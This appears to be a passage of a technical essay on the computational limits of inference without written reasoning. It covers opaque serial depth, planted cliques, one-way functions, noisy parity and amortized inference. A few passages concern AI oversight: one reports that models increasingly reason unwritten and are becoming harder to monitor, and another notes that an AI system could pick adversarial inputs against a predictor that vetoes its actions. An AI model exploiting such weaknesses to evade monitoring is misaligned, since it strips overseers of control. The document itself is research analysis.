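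*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much sequential computation an architecture can do between points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations between two such points. An elementary operation adds or multiplies two numbers, takes the larger or smaller of them, or applies a simple function to one number. In a standard transformer, opaque serial depth grows with the number of layers and only logarithmically with the length of the text. If the model reasons through a chain of uninterpretable internal states instead of written tokens, opaque serial depth grows with the number of layers times the length of that chain.

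Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google, at the maximum input length. The bounds range from 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. These are arithmetic steps, and a single useful operation can take many of them. For example, adding up 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12. The true depth could be lower, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Input length has little effect on the bounds, since doubling it adds only 20 steps for the largest model.

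### Real queries have a bounded length

The theorems support the second premise only in the limit as inputs grow and depth stays fixed, and real inputs may never get near that limit.

In the card example, combining moves in pairs takes ten rounds for a thousand moves and twenty for a million. In each round, attention has to fetch a neighbouring result, and a table with 3,600 entries has to combine the two. A network with several dozen layers could therefore, in principle, follow any sequence of moves that is likely to fit in its input. A wider network can use fewer rounds. For example, a table that combines four moves at once has about 13 million entries and reduces 1,024 moves to one result in five rounds. Storing the answer to every complete sequence is impractical even for eight moves, because there are 1.7 × 10^14 such sequences.

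Both definitions of depth must explicitly exclude giant lookup tables, because a large enough shallow circuit can store every answer for any single input length. To rule this out, He and colleagues fix the depth and the rate at which the circuit's size may grow before they let the input length increase. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the circuit's size to be polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Because of these restrictions, a ceiling of 1/60 gives no definite prediction for a particular network on sequences of 200 moves.

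Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024, without relying on an unproved conjecture, that a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence once the input is long enough relative to the network's width. This theorem doesn't help at realistic lengths either. Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 28 layers, it begins to apply at about 10^(10^34) tokens.

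The case for the second premise is stronger when the hidden state is large. A thousand card moves can be combined into a single move, which takes no more space to write down than any one of them. But if the hidden state were a computer's 1,000-bit memory, a table of the combined effect of even a few updates could need 2^1000 rows. Combining updates in pairs would then be useless unless the updates had special structure.

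Such queries are easy to construct. One example is a Bayesian network with 100,000 nodes whose probability tables reproduce the gates of a logic circuit 50,000 gates deep, with evidence that fixes all of the circuit's inputs. The posterior of the output is 0 or 1, and an ordinary program finds it with one lookup per node. Evaluating an arbitrary circuit is a P-complete problem, so if very shallow circuits could do it, they could do every efficient computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning in a world with known probabilities and rewards as another problem that shallow circuits probably can't solve. No one has proved that a particular network must fail on a particular query of this kind, but no general shortcut is known, and 50,000 dependent steps are several times the opaque serial depth of the largest Gemma 3 model.

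### What language models solve without written steps

Models do much worse on problems with several steps when they have to answer immediately than when they can write out their reasoning. Kurtulush tested three open-weight models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that take two to eight steps. The models solved between 14% and 40% of the problems with direct answers and between 74% and 94% with written reasoning. On two sets of mostly factual questions, written reasoning raised accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points.

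He and colleagues let reasoning models finish their chains of thought, then replaced the chains with filler and required an answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this lowered the accuracy of four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems. On two years of the AIME, a harder competition, the accuracy of the largest of the four, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 and 69 points.

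These losses measure how much the models depended on their chains of thought, not how well a single pass could do. Nobody knows the single-pass ceiling of either benchmark. A model that has learned to reason in a chain of thought may also fail without one on a task that a single pass could handle, as He and colleagues found. When they described the ring of 60 positions in words, Qwen3 models without chains of thought did no better on it than on A5, although the ring's single-pass ceiling is 1. The researchers had expected almost no loss on the ring.

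Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way take such students about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes more generally that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

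Part of the improvement comes from ordinary training. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss on text, so doing better on the training objective, which rewards good probabilities, goes along with more unwritten reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that some architecture changes also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) points out that GPT-6 Astra reportedly sends its data through the same layers more than once. If so, its 40 minutes may partly reflect extra depth before each token, which makes them weaker evidence of what a network without loops can do.

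The minutes a student spends on a problem are also a poor guide to its serial depth, because they measure human effort. The student may spend most of that time on approaches that fail, while a wide network could try many approaches in parallel or recognize the problem from its training.

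## How often realistic inference problems are hard

Bayesian networks that encode logical formulas or deep circuits show that hard posteriors exist, but the third premise requires them to be common. Its strong form is that hard posteriors are typical, so every efficient method would usually fail on a case drawn at random from a simple model. One way to test this is with planted problems, in which a program hides a pattern in random data and the query is where the pattern is.

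### A clique hidden in a random network

In one example of the planted clique problem, a network has a million nodes, and a separate fair coin flip determines whether each pair is linked. Then k nodes are chosen at random and every pair among them is linked, which makes them a clique. A program is given only the finished network and has to find the clique. A typical query is whether node 1 belongs to the clique. The prior probability that it does is k in a million.

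*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) describes how the difficulty depends on k, the size of the planted clique. In a random network of n nodes, cliques much larger than 2 log2 n almost never arise by chance. For a million nodes, this limit is about 40. No method can identify a smaller planted clique, because it can't be distinguished from accidental ones. A larger one is identifiable in principle, so the posterior for node 1 is close to 0 or 1. But every known polynomial-time method needs k to be at least some fixed fraction of √n, and √n is 1,000 in this example.

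Large cliques are easy to find because their members have unusually many links. A node has about 500,000 links, give or take 500. Belonging to a clique of 10,000 adds about 5,000 links, ten times the usual variation, so a program can pick out the members by choosing the nodes with the most links. A clique of 100 adds only about 50 links per member, too few to notice against that variation.

Guessing can make up for some of this. Suppose the clique has 500 members and the program guesses two of them correctly. Only about 250,000 other nodes have links to both, and the remaining 498 members are just numerous enough to stand out among them. The program needs about two million tries to find such a pair. With a clique of 100, it has to guess seven members, which takes about 6 × 10^21 tries. Extra search is therefore worthwhile only for cliques with slightly fewer than 1,000 members. For cliques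 of a few dozen nodes, the running time of the known methods grows faster than any polynomial in n.

### Evidence that the gap is real

Nobody has proved that the middle range is hard. An unconditional proof would also prove P ≠ NP, and Wein writes that no tools exist to derive this kind of hardness from P ≠ NP, since that conjecture concerns worst cases. The evidence is indirect, and part of it is that decades of effort have produced no efficient algorithm for this range. The algorithms in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) still require cliques of order √n.

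A second kind of evidence comes from studying methods that compute low-degree polynomials. The inputs are zeros and ones that record whether each pair of nodes is linked. Counting links takes a polynomial of degree 1, and counting triangles takes one of degree 3. Polynomials whose degree grows like log n can imitate many of the best known methods, including a version of belief propagation, which repeatedly updates the estimate at each node using its neighbours' estimates.

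The main theorem applies directly to the query about node 1. If k grows as a smaller power of n than √n, no polynomial of degree up to nearly (log n)² has a noticeably lower mean squared error than always answering with the prior, k/n, even though the data determine the answer. If k grows faster than √n, a polynomial of constant degree is almost perfectly accurate.

The theorem does not cover every efficient method. Computers evaluate determinants quickly, for example, even though a determinant is a polynomial of high degree. Lower bounds without a limit on degree exist for some exact computations. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, which is like the determinant but without minus signs. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that theorists had long considered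 this a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP. The result doesn't settle the question for predictors, because approximations can be enough for them, and an efficient randomized algorithm approximates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries.

Researchers also use reductions, which transform a random planted-clique network into a random instance of another problem, so that a fast method for the second problem would also solve the first. Such reductions link planted clique to sparse PCA, the task of finding a direction of high variance that involves only a few of many measured variables. They are harder to construct than reductions that convert formulas into Bayesian networks, because the transformed instances must follow the right probability distribution.

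Gaps like this appear in many problems, including community detection, clustering and random satisfiability. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) reports one for networks that hide several cliques, although its computational results depend on a conjecture about low-degree polynomials. The difficulty can also depend on which question one asks about the same data. If the hidden group is more densely linked than its surroundings but not fully linked, counting all the links in the network can be enough to detect the group, even when no known efficient method can identify its members.

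### One-way functions

Cryptography offers a more deliberate way to produce hard posteriors. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but given f(s) for a random string of bits s, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(s). Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. If no two inputs share an output, the posterior given f(s) puts probability 1 on s. A trainer can generate as many examples as needed by choosing s first and then computing f(s), but no efficient predictor can recover s from f(s) with more than negligible probability.

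Yes-or-no queries can be just as hard. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that no efficient method, given f(s) and a random selection of positions in s, can do noticeably better than a coin flip at guessing whether the selected bits contain an odd number of ones. The true posterior is 0 or 1 for every such query, but the best answer an efficient method can give is about 0.5. The strong form of the third premise is therefore correct for this query distribution.

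Levin constructed a single function that is one-way if any function is. It takes a program and some data as input, runs the program on the data for a limited number of steps, and outputs the program together with the result. If one-way functions exist, some program of fixed length computes one, and a random input contains that program with a fixed probability. Running many copies side by side then makes the combined function hard to invert. But if the program is 1,000 bits long, that fixed probability is 2^-1000. Knowing that a one-way function exists therefore gives us very little information about how often hard queries arise on their own.

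Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved a converse in 1989. A simulation of the world is a function that turns random bits into hidden causes and observed evidence. Inverting this function by choosing uniformly among the random bits that lead to the evidence would sample the hidden causes from their posterior. Impagliazzo and Luby showed that if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could do this approximately. So, apart from a technicality about input sizes, models that are easy to simulate but whose posteriors are typically hard to sample from exist if and only if one-way functions do.

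### Noisy parity

Hard posteriors can also arise from data that look like an ordinary learning problem. In noisy parity, for example, the secret is a list of 500 random bits. Each example is another random list of 500 bits, with a label that says whether both lists have a 1 in an odd number of positions. One label in ten is wrong, and the task is to predict the correct label of a new example.

About 940 examples carry enough information to determine the secret, and with 2,000 only one secret remains plausible, so the posterior for a new label is almost certain. If the labels had no errors, a program could find the secret quickly, because each example is a linear equation and Gaussian elimination solves 500 of them in a fraction of a second. But Gaussian elimination adds equations together, and when labels contain errors, a sum of 50 equations is right only about 50.0007% of the time. The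 program could instead pick 500 examples and hope that all their labels are correct, but they would be correct only about once in 10^23 attempts. In 2000, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a better algorithm, which takes roughly 2^(n / log n) steps for a secret of n bits, but this still grows much faster than any polynomial in n.

Low-degree polynomials fail on parity with or without errors, although Gaussian elimination easily solves the version without errors. So their failure on a problem suggests that it is hard, but does not rule out an efficient method of a different kind.

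### When a cipher falls

Replacing the bits with whole numbers that wrap around at some larger value gives a problem called learning with errors, which underlies much of lattice cryptography. Several new US standards designed to resist quantum computers use versions with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. In November 2026 Anthropic presented a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by outside cryptographers, the attack scales much better than earlier ones but needs vastly more computation than they do at the sizes in use, where the earlier attacks were already impractical. Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured versions, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

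A few weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods now in use on the internet. Nobody introduced these flaws by mistake when writing software, since they belong to the mathematics of the methods themselves. The newer US post-quantum standards work on different principles and are unaffected.

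Any list of supposedly unreachable posteriors is therefore provisional. But the general argument holds as long as at least one one-way function exists, even if nobody has identified it. If none existed, then by Impagliazzo and Luby's theorem, approximate inference would be efficient, for most evidence, in every model that a computer can simulate efficiently.

### Restoring an image from a few measurements

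*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) embeds a one-way function in a standard image-restoration task, though such functions may seem remote from realistic inference.

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each noise level, a network gives the direction in which to adjust the noisy image to make it more probable. If these directions are accurate, the model samples from its prior over images in polynomial time. Restoring an image is a posterior query, in which the program receives noisy measurements, each a weighted sum of the pixels, and has to sample from the images that could have produced them. There are fewer measurements than pixels. Filling in a missing region, sharpening a photograph and reconstructing an MRI scan all take this form. Rejection sampling, which draws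 images from the prior and keeps those that match the measurements, eventually works, but it takes time exponential in the number of measurements.

The simplest hard case would be a prior over pairs (s, f(s)), where f is a one-way function and only f(s) is observed. Such pairs are easy to generate. But at intermediate noise levels, a noisy pair could have come from many originals, and finding the right denoising direction might itself be hard. A diffusion model might then be unable to represent this prior at all.

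Gupta and colleagues avoid this by encoding f(s) differently. Each number in the second half follows a bell curve but can take only evenly spaced values, and one bit of f(s) determines whether those values are shifted by half a step. Heavy noise hides the spacing, so the numbers look the same whatever s is, and the directions are easy to compute. Under light noise, the original is easy to identify, so the directions are again easy to compute. A network of polynomial size can therefore compute them at every noise level that matters. The measurement reveals the second half with noise much smaller than the spacing, so f(s) can be read from it. Any sampler that draws from the correct posterior must return an s that produces this f(s), and so inverts f.

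If one-way functions exist, posterior sampling for this prior therefore takes more than polynomial time, even if the sampler is allowed to fail on a tenth of the measurements. If f has a constant-depth circuit, as many candidate one-way functions do, a shallow network can represent the prior, but no efficient procedure, iterative or not, can sample the posterior.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that sampling takes exponential time if some one-way function takes exponential time to invert. OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis weakens the case for this stronger assumption. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, explains that the algorithm counts the solutions of satisfiability formulas with short clauses in subexponential time. Szeider also confirms that the formal statement OpenAI verified by computer is the intended one, with a slightly weaker bound. If each output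 bit of a function depends on only a few input bits, inverting the function amounts to solving such a formula, so the simplest candidates for one-way functions cannot be exponentially hard to invert. The superpolynomial result is unaffected. The algorithm doesn't help in practice, because it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

### When the measurements make inference easy

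Inference can be hard even when the prior is simple. *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (Bruna and Han, 2024) starts from independent fair coins, each worth +1 or −1. Measuring noisy sums of the coins makes them dependent, much as a cough made the two diseases dependent. The posterior becomes an Ising model, which physicists use to describe interacting magnetic spins. There is good evidence that sampling from Ising models is hard in general.

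Bruna and Han also identify conditions under which sampling should be easy. If the measurements are very noisy, the posterior barely differs from the prior. If they are precise in every direction, the posterior has a single peak, which local methods find quickly. If they cover every pixel with the same amount of noise, restoration is ordinary denoising, which the network has already learned. The difficult cases are those where the measurements determine some combinations of pixels precisely but leave others uncertain.

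Their method, tilted transport, widens the easy range. It replaces the original problem with an equivalent one with a smoother prior and more informative measurements, samples from that, and uses the denoising network to convert the results into samples for the original problem. For the coins, sampling is provably efficient as long as the measurements constrain no direction much more than any other, meaning that the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix describing their precision differ by less than 1. Based on low-degree polynomials, hardness is expected to begin at the same threshold.

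Structure in the prior can also make inference easier. If the prior is Gaussian (bell-shaped) or a mixture of a few Gaussians, linear algebra gives the exact posterior. Natural photographs are more complicated, but approximate restoration methods have done well on them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this success but point out that all the methods fail on some inputs. The success suggests that photographs are not much like the distribution in their proof.

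### Ordinary queries that resemble the hard ones

Decoding a noisy radio message is very close to noisy parity. The message is the secret, the random lists specify how to compute each transmitted bit from it, and the received bits are the labels. If the lists are random, nobody knows how to decode long messages efficiently. Engineers therefore choose sparse, structured lists so that belief propagation can decode the message quickly. Cryptographers design a nearly identical inference problem to be as hard as possible.

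The difficulty of reconstructing a program's input from its output varies in the same way. Most of the text can be recovered after a program reformats a document, but a cryptographic hash function makes its input unrecoverable. Both kinds of problem can occur in everyday data. If a screenshot shows a long random password next to its hash, and someone blacks out the password, restoring the image requires inverting the hash function.

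Most hidden causes outside computing were not designed to be hidden, which is the main reason to doubt the strong form of the premise. They often leave several clues, as when a disease produces several symptoms or a river leaves sediment along its whole course. If five independent tests each favour a diagnosis by nine to one, together they favour it by 59,049 to one, and a program can work this out by multiplying. Wein observes that statistical problems with many samples from one fixed distribution tend to have no gap between what can be inferred at all and what can be inferred efficiently. Gaps appear when the number of unknowns grows along with the data. More clues also make a planted clique easy to find when it grows from 100 members to 10,000, because each member then has thousands of extra links.

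Inference can be hard even with plenty of evidence. In noisy parity, 2,000 examples are more than twice as many as are needed to determine the secret, yet a single example reveals almost nothing about any one bit of it. Inference is easy when clues are informative individually or in small groups. Low-degree polynomials can detect roughly the same kinds of clues. Symptoms and sediments usually provide them, but people who want to conceal something try to remove them. Hard posteriors are therefore more likely to arise in questions about encrypted messages, disguised code or deliberate deception than in diagnosing a cough.

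## Query distributions on which stored answers are good enough

The fourth premise is that neither stored nor hedged answers are good enough. A stored answer comes from a map from queries to probabilities that the network learned in training and can apply in a few steps, without working through the inference. The map doesn't have to be a literal table. Whether it is accurate enough depends on the query distribution. For some distributions, such a map is provably accurate on average, even though exact inference would take a long chain of updates.

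### When a cheap map is accurate

Stored answers work best when a small set of situations keeps recurring. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, tested this with artificial datasets of 10 to 30 points. Each point's output was a weighted sum of 20 known inputs, plus noise, and the task was to infer the 20 coefficients. When every dataset used one of just five settings of the coefficients, the better of their two networks had a squared error of 0.04, compared with 5.0 for ridge regression, a standard method that fits each dataset from scratch. With 50 possible settings, the network's error rose to 2.4, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 62% of the time. Yet those queries were not hard, because the settings were so far apart that a program scoring all 50 against the data would almost always have found the right one.

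Queries rarely repeat exactly, so it helps if a stored answer is also nearly right for similar queries. A NASA satellite records about a million light spectra a day, and scientists want a carbon dioxide estimate from each. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) uses this as an example of a task where training a network once is worthwhile. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) shows mathematically that if a very flexible inference network trains on inputs with added noise, then under simplifying assumptions its best output is a weighted average of the answers for its training examples, in which the examples nearest the input count most.

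Averaging over neighbours fails when a small change in the query can reverse the answer. In noisy parity, flipping one bit of a new example can flip its correct label, and adding one clause to a logical formula can remove its last solution. Averaging also requires too many stored answers when queries vary in many independent ways. Storing answers at ten values of each input takes 1,000 entries for three inputs and 10^20 for twenty.

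A map that takes little compute also does well when several clues point the same way. If five independent tests each favour a diagnosis by nine to one and the prior odds are even, the correct posterior is 99.998%. A network that ignored two of the tests would answer 99.86%, which raises the expected log loss by only about 0.001. This works only because each test is informative by itself, unlike the examples in noisy parity.

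### Reusing parts of an answer

Even when whole queries don't repeat, parts of them may. In the military hierarchy from Gershman and Goodman's experiments, the general defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior does and 0.3 if his superior stays loyal. If both of a captain's subordinates have defected, the probability that the captain has defected is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%.

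Now suppose we learn that a second captain has also defected, and we want the probability that the general has. We can start from the stored 84.5% without going back to the subordinates. From that figure alone, the probability that the general has defected is 0.845 × 0.7 + 0.155 × 0.3, or 64%. The second captain's defection multiplies the odds by 7/3, which raises the probability to 80%.

People appear to take such shortcuts. Besides finding correlations between answers, Gershman and Goodman measured response times in a second experiment and analysed data from 103 people. Those who had already answered the simpler query were faster on the harder one than on a comparable query with no reusable part. There was no reliable speed-up when the simpler query came last. The difference between the two orders was only just statistically significant, so this is modest evidence.

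Storing every partial result would take too much memory. Gershman and Goodman suggest that frequent inferences are more worth storing than rare ones, and that a complex inference isn't worth storing if it can be built from simpler stored ones. In 2020, Ishita Dasgupta, Gershman and two colleagues developed the first suggestion into a theory of human error. They proposed that people have a limited-capacity mental map from queries to posteriors, and that this map becomes most accurate for the queries people meet most often.

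This could explain why some studies find that people neglect prior probabilities while others find that they give too little weight to new evidence. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both errors by changing the queries that people practised on. People later underweighted whichever of the two, prior or evidence, had been the poorer guide during practice. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* suggests that vision may work similarly, using stored mappings for frequently needed inferences and slower iterative inference for novel or ambiguous images.

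Reusing stored answers reduces the total work, but combining them still takes sequential steps. Even with a stored table of the result of every pair of card moves, a network needs ten rounds of lookups to combine a thousand moves.

### Predicting from a short window

For one common kind of query, predicting the next item in a sequence, a general bound limits the error of stored answers. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) compares a table of stored answers with a predictor that knows the process generating the sequence and uses the entire past. For each possible run of the last L observations, the table lists the probabilities of what comes next. If the past and the future share I bits of information, the table's average error is at most I/L bits per prediction. This error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which is the extra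 log loss the table incurs.

Intuitively, bad predictions provide information. If the table predicts poorly because it lacks some fact about the distant past, the next observation is surprising and reveals part of that fact. That observation is now inside the window, where it improves later predictions. The distant past can contribute only I bits, so the table cannot keep predicting poorly for this reason for long.

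The proof considers a block of L consecutive observations. Everything before the block carries at most I bits of information about the observations in it. By the chain rule for information, this total is the sum of what the earlier past adds about each observation once the preceding observations in the block are known. At each step, the window contains every observation in the block so far, so the table's error is no larger than the corresponding term. The L errors therefore add up to at most I, and their average is at most I/L.

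In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes at random from step to step, and each observation depends on the current state. The past can influence the future only through that state, so with 16 hidden states, past and future share at most log2 16 = 4 bits of information. If the observations are binary, a table over the last 20 of them has 2^20 entries, about a million, and an average error of at most 4/20 = 0.2 bits.

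The exact method updates 16 probabilities after every observation. The table replaces this chain of updates with a single lookup, and the guarantee holds however far back the dependencies reach. Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that repeats a fixed binary sequence forever. If the sequence is random and 1,000 digits long, the last 20 digits almost always identify the current position, and so the next digit.

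An error of 0.2 bits is small but not negligible, since it allows the predicted probability to differ from the correct one by up to 0.26 on average. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.02 bits takes a window of 200 observations, and a literal table for that window would have about 10^60 entries. Sharan and colleagues prove that for some hidden Markov models no predictor can reach such an error with a much shorter window, even with unlimited computation. A network might still compress the table if many of its entries are similar.

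Learning the table takes a lot of data, because each context has to occur often enough to show what follows it. The 16-state model has fewer than 300 probabilities, which a modest amount of data could in principle determine. But Sharan and colleagues show that, for some families of models, no efficient learner can do much better than fill in the table. With n states and d possible observations, reaching an average error of ε takes a number of observations that grows like d raised to a multiple of (log n)/ε.

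This result assumes that certain random constraint problems are hard to refute. Embedding noisy parity in the sequence gives a similar bound for small alphabets, such as binary observations. These bounds apply to every efficient learner, including one that searches internally, but not to a predictor that is given the model's probabilities, for which exact prediction is easy.

### What an average can hide

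Sharan and colleagues also treat their theorem as a warning about average error. A table with a short window cannot capture a plot, but it can still score well at predicting the next word, because most words depend mainly on their neighbours. A predictor with an average error of 0.2 bits could assign a probability of 50% on one prediction in five, even if the older past completely determines those outcomes. They suggest scoring a model only at chosen points, as reading comprehension tests do.

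In the shuffled-cards example, the difficulty depends on the query. If each of the 60 permitted moves is equally likely at every step, whatever the earlier moves were, the best prediction is 1/60 for every move, which requires no memory. Training a network only to predict the next move therefore doesn't reward keeping track of the cards. But if the query asks for the current order of the cards, the correct posterior puts probability 1 on a single order, and constant-depth circuits can do no better than 1/60.

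Suppose instead that the observer repeatedly sees 999 moves followed by the cards themselves. Someone who tracks the cards can predict each reveal with certainty, while a predictor that always answers 1/60 incurs an extra loss of log2 60, or 5.9 bits, at each reveal. Since reveals make up one observation in a thousand, learning to track the cards lowers the average loss only from 5.907 to 5.901 bits. The theorem's bound is almost exact here. A window of 999 observations just misses the previous reveal, and the bound for that window is 5.907/999, or 0.006 bits.

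Training on sequences may therefore give a network almost no incentive to do a computation that a later question will require. The incentive is largest when the trainer asks for the order of the cards in every training query.

### The amortization gap

The window theorem compares the best possible table with the exact answer. A trained inference network has two further sources of error. First, its answers may come from a family of distributions that is too simple. For example, a family that treats diseases A and B as independent cannot represent explaining away. The approximation gap is the error of the family's best member. Second, a network shared across queries may not pick the best member for each one. The amortization gap is the extra error compared with optimizing within the family separately for each query.

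In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), Cremer, Li and Duvenaud measured both gaps in small image models. A variational autoencoder has a generator that turns a short list of hidden numbers into an image, and an encoder that estimates the posterior over those numbers from an image. The researchers optimized the approximate posterior separately for each of 100 to 1,000 training images and compared these with the encoder's answers. The table gives the gaps in nats (log loss with natural logarithms) for encoders that treated the hidden numbers as independent.

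| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Simplified colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 14.8 | 37.5 |

These measurements are mainly of historical interest, since the encoders for the first two datasets had only two hidden layers of 200 units. Widening those layers to 500 units reduced the amortization gap on the clothing images to 3.1. Widening can also cause overfitting. Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder did worse on new images than expected from its results on the training images. Shu and colleagues reduced the total gap on new handwritten digits from 8.5 to 6.3 nats by smoothing the encoder, but this slightly increased the gap on characters from many alphabets.

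The approximation gaps may also understate how hard inference is in general. Cremer and colleagues found that the generator, which trains together with the encoder, adapts so that its posteriors fit the encoder's simple family of distributions. A predictor of real events cannot rely on the process that generates those events to adapt in this way.

### When the gap can close

Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, study which models allow an ideal network to close the amortization gap completely. In their basic setting, a dataset contains many observations, each with its own hidden variable, and the network sees one observation at a time. The network can close the gap only if equal observations have the same best answer.

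This is always true in simple hierarchical models, where each observation depends only on its own hidden variable and on parameters that all observations share. In one such model with 10,000 observations, separate optimization fits 20,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each hidden variable, while the ideal map from observations to answers has only three. With a suitable network, Margossian and Blei also closed the gap for a model of 10,000 clothing images.

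In a hidden Markov model, two identical observations can require different answers because their neighbours differ. Margossian and Blei prove that for some of these models the gap remains unless the network receives the whole sequence, in which case it can close trivially. Their negative result therefore concerns missing information. A predictor that receives the complete query has all the information, but limited depth or imperfect training may still prevent it from answering.

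More recent networks take a whole dataset as input. In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) compared such networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that runs afresh on each dataset. They judged both by how well their posteriors predicted data. The table shows the results for a transformer that learned a flexible family of distributions.

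| Task | One pass | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a 100-dimensional bell curve (squared error) | 102.5 | 102.4 |
| Linear regression, 100 inputs (squared error) | 29.4 | 18.7 |
| Nonlinear regression, 25 inputs (squared error) | 102.6 | 98.1 |
| Linear classification, 100 inputs (accuracy) | 68.7% | 62.1% |

The network came close to the sampler or beat it on most tasks, but it was clearly worse on linear regression with 100 inputs. This failure is surprising if difficulty comes from computational hardness, because the exact posterior for linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior can be found by solving a system of linear equations. Still, solving 100 equations takes many operations, so a procedure that refined its answer could plausibly help. The sampler's lower accuracy on the classification task suggests that it is an imperfect standard for comparison.

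### When the queries change

All of these results depend on the network receiving the kind of queries it trained on. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, show that a network can fail badly on other queries, even in a simple problem. The unknown is a list of ten numbers, each with a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The data are the same ten numbers plus noise with variance 1. The exact posterior for each number is normal, with mean equal to half the observed value and variance 1/2.

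Mishra and colleagues trained a network on 1,024 simulated examples. When all ten observed values were close to 2, its posterior had almost zero variance, although it should have been quite unsure. Such data are not unusual, since about 3% of simulated examples lie at least as far from the centre. Intractability doesn't explain the failure either, because the correct answer requires only halving each number.

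Their remedy relies on a consequence of Bayes' rule that, for any given evidence, the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, is the same for every hypothesis. In the table for the coughing patient, 0.064/0.372, 0.090/0.523 and 0.018/0.105 all come to about 0.17, the overall probability of a cough. If a network's answers give different ratios for different hypotheses, at least some of the answers are wrong. Penalizing this variation in training doesn't require knowing the true hypothesis, so the network can be trained on real data as well as simulations.

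With 32 additional observations centred on 3, the network became almost exactly right, even on data further out. Mishra and colleagues also tried the method on air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. The ordinary network was highly inaccurate for many countries, but the network with the extra penalty closely matched a standard sampler for all but one. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference (2026)* also recommends these penalties, because training only on simulations from the prior may not produce robust posteriors. The method works less well when the network must also estimate the likelihood. Because it changes only the training, the network still answers in one pass, so poor answers to unfamiliar queries can sometimes be improved without adding iteration.

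Some networks also work well on problems larger than those they trained on. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference (2026)* tests a network on problems with more unknowns, more data points, or both. When only the number of data points exceeded the training range, the network took 0.02 seconds per problem and a standard sampler took 95 seconds. Its posterior was about ten times as far from the correct one as the sampler's, measured by how far samples would have to move to match. Reweighting the network's samples by the prior and likelihood raised the total time to a quarter of a second and made the result more accurate than the sampler's. When only the number of unknowns exceeded the training range, the sampler was more accurate even after reweighting, but when both numbers did, the reweighted network was slightly more accurate.

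The type of shift also matters. Shreshtth and colleagues tested their networks on data whose noise was skewed or had several peaks. In most cases, the better network's error stayed close to its error with ordinary noise, but in the worst case it roughly doubled.

Rare queries can cause the same failures even when the distribution doesn't shift, because they have few training examples near them and contribute little to the average loss. Mishra and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible network would learn the exact posterior from unlimited simulations, but with a finite number its errors can be arbitrarily large.

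An adversary can look for such weak points. In 2023, Manuel Gloeckler, Michael Deistler and Jakob Macke showed that tiny, targeted changes to the data could drastically alter the posteriors produced by amortized networks, including one for a model of a neuron. They also proposed a defence, which Mishra and colleagues say trades some accuracy for robustness. The problem is especially relevant when people use a predictor to veto another AI system's actions, because that system's proposals determine which queries the predictor receives.

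## When a hedged probability is the best affordable answer

The fourth premise also requires that hedged answers not be good enough. That depends on how much loss hedging adds and whether more computation could reduce it.

### What a hedge costs

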